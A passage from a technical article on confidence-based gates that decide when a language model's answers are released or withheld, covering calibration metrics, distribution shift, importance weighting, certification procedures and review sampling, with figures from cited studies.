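Both models got only about 5% of SimpleQA questions right. An AUROC of 0.67 is of little use when so few answers are right. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a gate could release only the top-scoring 10% of answers and almost nine in ten of those would still be wrong.

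Confidence scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones can be well calibrated on one dataset and badly calibrated on another. The same study tested a comparison method that gives a confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics, the larger model's ECE was 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance. This would happen if it gave almost every problem a confidence near its 83% accuracy. On SimpleQA, where accuracy was 5%, the ECE rose to 0.756.

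In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small companion network to predict from Qwen3-8B's activations whether each of its answers was right. The companion was trained while Qwen3-8B learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. The next table gives average ECE and AUROC over five sets of mathematics problems and five sets of factual questions. The companion's ECE comes from a version also trained on the success rate for each question, and its AUROC from a version trained only on whether each answer was right.

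| Score | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over ten runs | 0.129 / 0.904 | 0.322 / 0.739 |
| Average token probability | 0.172 / 0.843 | 0.559 / 0.717 |
| P(True) | 0.343 / 0.859 | 0.531 / 0.694 |
| Stated confidence trained with a Brier penalty | 0.105 / 0.857 | 0.354 / 0.666 |
| Companion network | 0.103 / 0.896 | 0.104 / 0.726 |

The companion stayed calibrated because its average confidence fell along with the model's accuracy. Agreement ranked answers best on both kinds of question, but its average on the factual ones was 63%, twice the model's accuracy. All the AUROCs fell on the factual questions, probably because those questions were harder to rank. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that transfer failed, because agreement has no training to transfer and still lost 0.165, almost as much as the companion's 0.170.

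Learning a confidence score does not require labels. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) has a model answer each holdout question twice and trains a predictor to tell from the activations whether the two answers would match. It then uses isotonic regression to adjust the predictions to the observed rate of matches. In use, the model answers each question only once.

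Without shift, this score had an average ECE of 0.083 and an AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.197 and 0.655 for token probabilities. Its ECE was 0.076 when the holdout and test questions were in different groups of languages, 0.095 when they came from different sets of mathematics problems, and 0.157 when they came from different sets of factual questions. The summary of these shifts gives no AUROC, so it is unclear how well the score still ranked right answers above wrong ones. Adjusting ordinary token probabilities in the same way raised ECE from 0.101 to 0.140 between the mathematics sets. Like a semantic entropy probe, this predictor may miss errors that the model makes consistently, as Zollo and colleagues acknowledge.

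Whether calibration or ranking holds up better can depend on the score. Learned confidence can keep much of its calibration as long as accuracy does not collapse, while agreement becomes badly overconfident but ranks answers better. An operator who can label some new questions should prefer the score with the better ranking, since raising the threshold can compensate for overconfidence. Calibration matters more if the old threshold has to stay.

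### Where the ranking holds up

Some results are much more favourable to confidence gates. In tests by Zollo and colleagues, agreement over 100 runs had an average AUROC of 0.836 across 36 combinations of reasoning model and question set. The average was 0.894 for five Qwen3 models on TriviaQA. Huang and colleagues also used Qwen3 models and TriviaQA, but reported an AUROC of 0.51 for semantic entropy, which is hard to reconcile with the newer results. Perhaps the models in the newer tests gave more varied answers across runs because they reasoned before answering. Huang and colleagues may also have resampled near-certain errors, in which case their figure may not describe an ordinary mix of answers.

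*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), reviewing earlier work, also says that semantic entropy performs strongly across tasks and on unseen prompts. It notes that comparing repeated answers is a sound way to find arbitrary errors but misses consistent ones. How well a gate works on new inputs therefore depends partly on which kind of error the model makes on them.

A learned score can also still work after some changes to the model. Ni and colleagues trained their companion on data from one stage of the model's training and used the companion at another stage. AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893, and ECE between 0.092 and 0.119. The results were less consistent for later versions of a model that had learned to reason about its confidence. Learning to do this probably changed the model's activations more.

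### From small open models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 30 billion parameters. *AbstentionBench* included larger ones, but its newest commercial models, GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024. The logical limits apply to models of any size, because a probability over answers leaves out how familiar the question is, and comparing repeated runs cannot reveal an error that every run contains.

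The error rates are less likely to carry over to frontier models, because these encode more rare facts and search can supply others. But the experiments give little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem. After instruction tuning, near-certain errors made up 7.9% of all answers from Qwen3-8B and 9.3% from Qwen3-14B.

Newer models still answer many questions they should decline. The AA-Omniscience results for Claude Fable 5.1 imply that it declined only about a quarter of the questions it did not answer correctly. In UtilityBench, refusal rates differed widely between recent models. Neither test shows whether a good external score would have ranked the wrong answers lower.

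An operator can measure part of the problem by collecting 100 wrong answers from the deployed model, running each question ten more times, and counting how many produce the same wrong answer every time. If 12 do, the true share of such errors is probably between 6% and 20%. A threshold on agreement can withhold these errors only by withholding every answer.

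## Repairing the gate under shift

In the earlier example of a change of prime minister, the model still gave the old name with the same score. An operator who sees only questions, answers and scores cannot tell this case from one in which the government stayed in office. Any rule that uses only this information makes the same decision in both cases, so if it releases the name when the name is right, it also releases it when the name is wrong. A guarantee under shift therefore needs either new labels or an assumption about what has stayed the same.

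| Repair | What has to hold | What the operator needs from current use |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight the old labels | Each input keeps its correctness probability, and the holdout set contains every kind of input | unlabelled inputs |
| Set a threshold for each group | Within each group, the mix of inputs and the model's accuracy stay the same | the group of each input |
| Add a novelty score | The model is wrong more often on unfamiliar inputs | nothing |
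| Train the score on shifted examples | The new shift resembles the shifts in the training examples | nothing |
| Label new outputs | The next inputs resemble the newly labelled ones | labels |

### Reweighting the old labels

In the earlier chatbot example, the share of easy questions fell from 80% to 30%, and selective risk rose from 4.2% to 12.2%. The operator can calculate the new risk from the old holdout set by giving each example a weight:

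$$w(x)=\frac{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in use}}{\text{frequency of } x \text{ in the holdout set}} .$$

This is *importance weighting*. Easy questions get a weight of $0.30/0.80=0.375$ and hard ones $0.70/0.20=3.5$. Among 1,000 holdout questions, the gate releases 720 easy answers, 14.4 of them wrong on average, and 100 hard answers, 20 of them wrong. The weighted risk is

$$\frac{14.4\times0.375+20\times3.5}{720\times0.375+100\times3.5}=\frac{75.4}{620}=12.2\%.$$

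The operator only has to sort current questions into easy and hard, without checking any new answers. Repeating the calculation at other thresholds shows which would meet the risk limit under the new mix. If there are no obvious groups, the operator can train a classifier to tell current inputs from holdout inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input an 80% chance of being current, that input's weight is $0.8/0.2=4$.

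Reweighting makes the old labels less informative, because 70% of the total weight now falls on the 200 hard questions. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{2562.5}\approx 390 .$$

The 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 390 labels from the new mix, so margins of error are about 1.6 times as wide as they would be with 1,000 labels from that mix.

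Reweighting cannot account for inputs that never occur in the holdout set, because they have no labels to weight. Suppose one question in ten now concerns a product launched after the holdout set was collected, and the gate releases all the answers about it. If the other questions follow the 30/70 mix, selective risk could be anywhere from 10% to 26%, depending on how many of the new answers are wrong. Very rare inputs are almost as much of a problem. If the holdout set had contained two questions about the product, each would have a weight of 50, and two labels would determine the estimate for a tenth of all questions.

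### A certificate or a refusal

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used importance weighting to provide a guarantee. The operator sets a maximum selective risk $\alpha$ and a minimum coverage $\beta$, the latter to rule out a gate that withholds nearly everything. The procedure returns a threshold only if it can certify, with a chosen confidence, that the threshold meets both limits.

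The guarantee assumes covariate shift and a known bound $B$ on the weights, so no input may be more than $B$ times as common in use as in the holdout set, which excludes entirely new inputs. For each threshold, the procedure tests coverage on current inputs, which need no labels, and risk on the old labels. To test risk, it adds up $w(L-\alpha)$ over the released answers, where $w$ is the weight, $\alpha$ is the risk limit, and $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A negative total means that the weighted risk is below the limit. With a 10% limit, the chatbot's total is $34.4-82=-47.6$ under the old mix and $75.4-62=+13.4$ under the new one, so the gate fails under the new mix. The actual tests also leave a margin for chance and for errors in the weights.

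Knowing only the bound $B$ is not enough to find a suitable threshold. Liu and colleagues proved that, in a case where the limit and the floor are both 50%, no valid procedure can reliably find one, however much data it has. An operator rarely sees the same question twice, so they cannot tell which individual questions have become more common. The practical version therefore divides inputs into groups in advance and assumes that the frequency of every input in a group has changed by the same factor.

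The amount of data needed depends on how close the coverage floor is to the highest coverage the risk limit allows. If that maximum is 65%, raising the floor from 60% to 62.5% halves the gap and requires about four times as many labels and unlabelled inputs. In three families of simulations, the number of labels needed grew at close to this rate.

The number of labels needed also depends on which answers the gate releases. In the chatbot example, the 820 released holdout answers have an effective sample size of about 290. If the gate released only the 720 easy answers, they would all have the same weight, so their effective sample size would be 720. The effective sample size of the whole holdout set is 390 in both cases. In one set of simulations, the number of labels needed had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a measure based on the released answers and 0.03 with the effective sample size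 of the whole set. A second set gave weaker support, with a correlation of 0.50 for the measure based on the released answers.

Liu and colleagues tested the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings. It certified thresholds in 583 of them with exact weights, but in only eight with estimated weights. None of the certified thresholds exceeded the risk limit or fell below the coverage floor. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact returned thresholds in every setting, but violated the risk limit or the coverage floor in about 18% of runs.

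In one setting, the version with estimated weights needed about 1.05 million examples to succeed every time, 64 times as many as the version with exact weights. Some of this difference comes from other ways in which the two versions differ. Dividing the inputs into more groups also increased the number of examples needed. With about a million examples, the procedure always succeeded with four groups, succeeded 72% of the time with eight, and never succeeded with 16.

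A test on real data used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, for the holdout set and NewsQA, which uses news articles, for the new questions. The error limit was 10% and the coverage floor was 60%. The procedure refused to approve a threshold in all 2,000 trials, half with Llama-3-8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A later analysis of labelled NewsQA answers estimated that the highest coverage within the error limit was 5% for Llama and 21% for DeepSeek, both below the floor, so refusing was right. The simpler method approved a threshold for Llama in 99.9% of its trials, and about 28% of the answers released at those thresholds were wrong.

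The procedure can refuse a safe gate because there are too few labels, too few current inputs or too many groups. It reports whether the risk test or the coverage test failed, but a failed risk test does not show whether more labels would help. More labels would not have helped here, because the models were too inaccurate to meet the operator's demands. The remaining options were to use a better model, lower the coverage floor or raise the risk limit.

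The 2,000 refusals also provide no evidence about how often a certificate would be wrong on real questions. That rate depends on the groups. When Liu and colleagues simulated a shift in which the error-prone inputs within a group became more common, the procedure certified thresholds whose risk exceeded the limit.

### Known groups and unknown ones

Separate thresholds for each group avoid the need to estimate weights. In tests by Salem and colleagues, they removed most violations but greatly reduced coverage. They also require more labels. The minimum of 59 error-free released answers for a 5% limit applies to each group, so 20 groups need at least 1,180. A new kind of question has no labelled group from which to set a threshold.

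A system could assign each input to the most similar known group and use a stricter threshold for inputs that resemble none of them. *SHIFT-JEV*, from October 2026, tested this on two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, that choose from a list of options. It measured similarity by the distance between the models' internal representations of the inputs. For the stricter threshold, it used the lower-risk of two candidates, one set on ordinary data and the other on two practice shifts. The tests covered nine other shifts, with three training runs for each model.

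Assigning inputs to groups made almost no difference, because the practice shifts seldom led to a stricter threshold. With or without the groups, the smaller model exceeded a 10% limit in 4 of 27 tests, and the larger model exceeded it in the 6 already mentioned. Applying the stricter threshold to every input reduced these counts to 3 and 2, but lowered the larger model's coverage from 60% to 53%. The researchers noticed this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. None of these thresholds is guaranteed to work under a shift outside the labelled data.

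### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A novelty score measures how far an input is from the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) used one to withhold poor summaries and translations, a method they called *selective generation*. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a filter that checks only the input works with any model and makes the reason for withholding clear.

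However, withholding every unfamiliar input is too cautious, because it also withholds correct answers. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a model on SQuAD and tested it on five other collections of questions. It correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions and 40% to 48% of the questions in four of the other five collections.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derived a better criterion from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Let $p_c(x)$ describe how common input $x$ is among the inputs that the model gets right, and $p_w(x)$ how common it is among those it gets wrong. The best gate ranks inputs by the *likelihood ratio* $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$. If $a$ is the model's overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

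$$\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}=\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the correctness probability. The likelihood ratio therefore puts inputs in the same order as Chow's rule.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. Questions about fonts make up 1% of those it gets right and 0.5% of those it gets wrong, a ratio of 2, so it is right on 89% of font questions. Questions about tax make up 20% of those it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, a ratio of 0.5, so it is right on 67% of tax questions. A novelty filter would withhold answers to the font questions because they are rare, even though the model is more likely to be wrong on the common tax questions.

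A covariate shift also leaves the order unchanged. If an input becomes three times as common, it does so among both the right and the wrong answers, so the factor cancels out of the ratio. In practice, the ratio is hard to estimate for inputs with few similar training examples, and a shift often makes these inputs more common.

Heng and Soh estimated the ratio for image classifiers by comparing an image's distance to training images the classifier got right with its distance to those it got wrong. They then added the gap between the two largest logits. They got the following results for one classifier on ImageNet and six altered versions of it, including sketches and damaged photographs.

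| Score | Average normalised AURC |
|---|---|
| Distance to all training images | 0.474 |
| Distance to right images compared with wrong ones | 0.225 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.200 |
| Comparison of distances plus logit gap | 0.163 |

Most of the improvement in the distance score came from using the classifier's mistakes. The logit gap alone still beat the distance score, but combining the two worked best. The combination's advantage depends on labels. When it used only 0.1% of the labelled images, it was no better than the logit gap on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On product reviews from a shifted source, the best combination lowered normalised AURC only from 0.401 to 0.387. Heng and Soh leave generated text to future work.

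Combining signals can also make a gate worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) added a simple distance to two confidence scores for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881. Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images rose from 8 to 34. With a 5% risk limit and 1,000 labels for setting the threshold, coverage fell from 85% to 81%. With 250 labels, the combined score gave no acceptable threshold, while the confidence scores alone still covered 71%. The experiments used one trained network and only clean, unshifted images, so they leave open whether the distance would help under shift.

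*SHIFT-JEV* did test distance under shift. Adding it to a learned confidence score raised the total number of violations across three risk limits from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one. Distance alone ranked answers little better than chance. It is a poor guide when an unfamiliar task is easy, or when familiar-looking questions lead to confident errors. Gogulapati's score also used distances only to images the classifier got right, so neither experiment tested Heng and Soh's ratio.

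### Training the score on shifted examples

Kamath and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether their question-answering model was right. The classifier's inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from one other collection, then tested it on a mix of SQuAD and a third collection that was not in its training data. The table shows averages over all 20 pairs of collections.

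| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The shifted examples helped, but the gap to a perfect ranking remained large. At 80% accuracy, more than half of the improvement came from training a classifier, even without the shifted examples. Those examples helped most when the two unfamiliar collections were similar, such as when both used text from web searches. Nothing helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

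The classifier had an advantage mainly when the test questions mixed SQuAD with other sources, and almost none when all or none of them came from SQuAD. An answer with a probability of 0.6 was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere, so a single threshold on that probability could not separate answers with very different risks. The coverages in the table come from thresholds chosen with the test labels, which an operator facing an unknown shift would not have.

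The results in *SHIFT-JEV* fit this explanation. Its learned score was trained partly on the two practice shifts and used the number of options and the margin between the two most probable ones. With the same method for setting the threshold, the smaller model exceeded a 10% limit in 5 of 27 tests using the learned score and in 15 using the highest probability. For the larger model, the counts were 3 and 5. Yet AURC hardly improved for the smaller model and was slightly worse for the larger one. A probability of 0.7 means something different with four options than with 77, and the learned score seems to have made such cases comparable without ranking answers better within each task.

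The advantage did not carry over to the Qwen3 models before fine-tuning. For these, the full learned score gave no acceptable threshold at a 10% limit, while using the highest probability as the score let the larger model answer 53% of shifted inputs without a violation.

### What to do with new labels

An operator who can label outputs from current use can estimate how the shift affected the model. Salem and colleagues found, after changing the prompt, that a new threshold can bring risk back to its old level. But small samples make this unreliable. *SHIFT-JEV* retrained its models on new tasks and then set a threshold for each task with 160 further labels. On requests to a voice assistant, the larger model answered 67%, with 3.5% wrong. On financial tweets, it answered 22 of 300, and six of those answers were wrong.

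New labels can also improve the model itself. Kamath and colleagues got a lower AURC by adding examples from the new collection to the question-answering model's training data than by using them to train the classifier. In *SHIFT-JEV*, 300 labelled banking questions raised the smaller model's accuracy on such questions from 18% to 47%.

Unlabelled data can help an operator decide when to collect labels. In *SHIFT-JEV*, an alarm that tracked the unfamiliarity of inputs detected 97% to 98% of complete changes of task, after about a dozen inputs. It missed nearly every case in which only the frequency of the correct options changed, as when a news service receives more sports articles, and alarms based on confidence missed these too. An alarm that counted how often the model chose each option detected 95% of these cases for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 inputs.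 A system that writes free text has no fixed options to count, but an operator could count topics instead.

An alarm does not show whether risk has risen; in these tests, the changes in option frequency did little harm to accuracy. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm usually reduced violations, but not always enough. On MMLU, the share of simulated runs above the 10% limit fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On the voice-assistant requests, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model, even though coverage fell from 14% to 5%.

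### Checking withheld answers too

Regular checks of released answers measure the risk directly. Suppose reviewers check 100 randomly chosen released answers each week and raise an alarm if nine or more are wrong. In the chatbot example, they would raise a false alarm about once in 40 weeks at the old risk of 4.2%. At the new risk of 12.2%, they would have an 87% chance of raising an alarm each week.

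These checks do not cover the withheld answers. If the operator raises the threshold after a bad week, reviewers stop seeing answers that score just below it. If a later update makes the model reliable on those questions, the operator will have no evidence for lowering the threshold again. The checks also cannot measure how many right answers the gate withholds or how well the score ranks answers overall.

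The remedy is to check a random sample of withheld answers as well. Under the new mix, the chatbot's gate releases answers to 620 of every 1,000 questions and withholds 380. Suppose reviewers check 62 of the released answers and 19 of the withheld ones. Each released answer they check then represents 10 released answers, and each withheld answer represents 20 withheld ones. If 14 of the 19 withheld answers are right, the gate is withholding about 280 right answers per 1,000 questions.

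This is importance weighting again, except that the operator knows the weights exactly because they chose the sampling rates. An operator considering a lower threshold can sample more heavily just below the current one, as long as every answer has a known chance of selection. User complaints cannot replace this sample, because they concern only released answers and miss errors that users did not notice.
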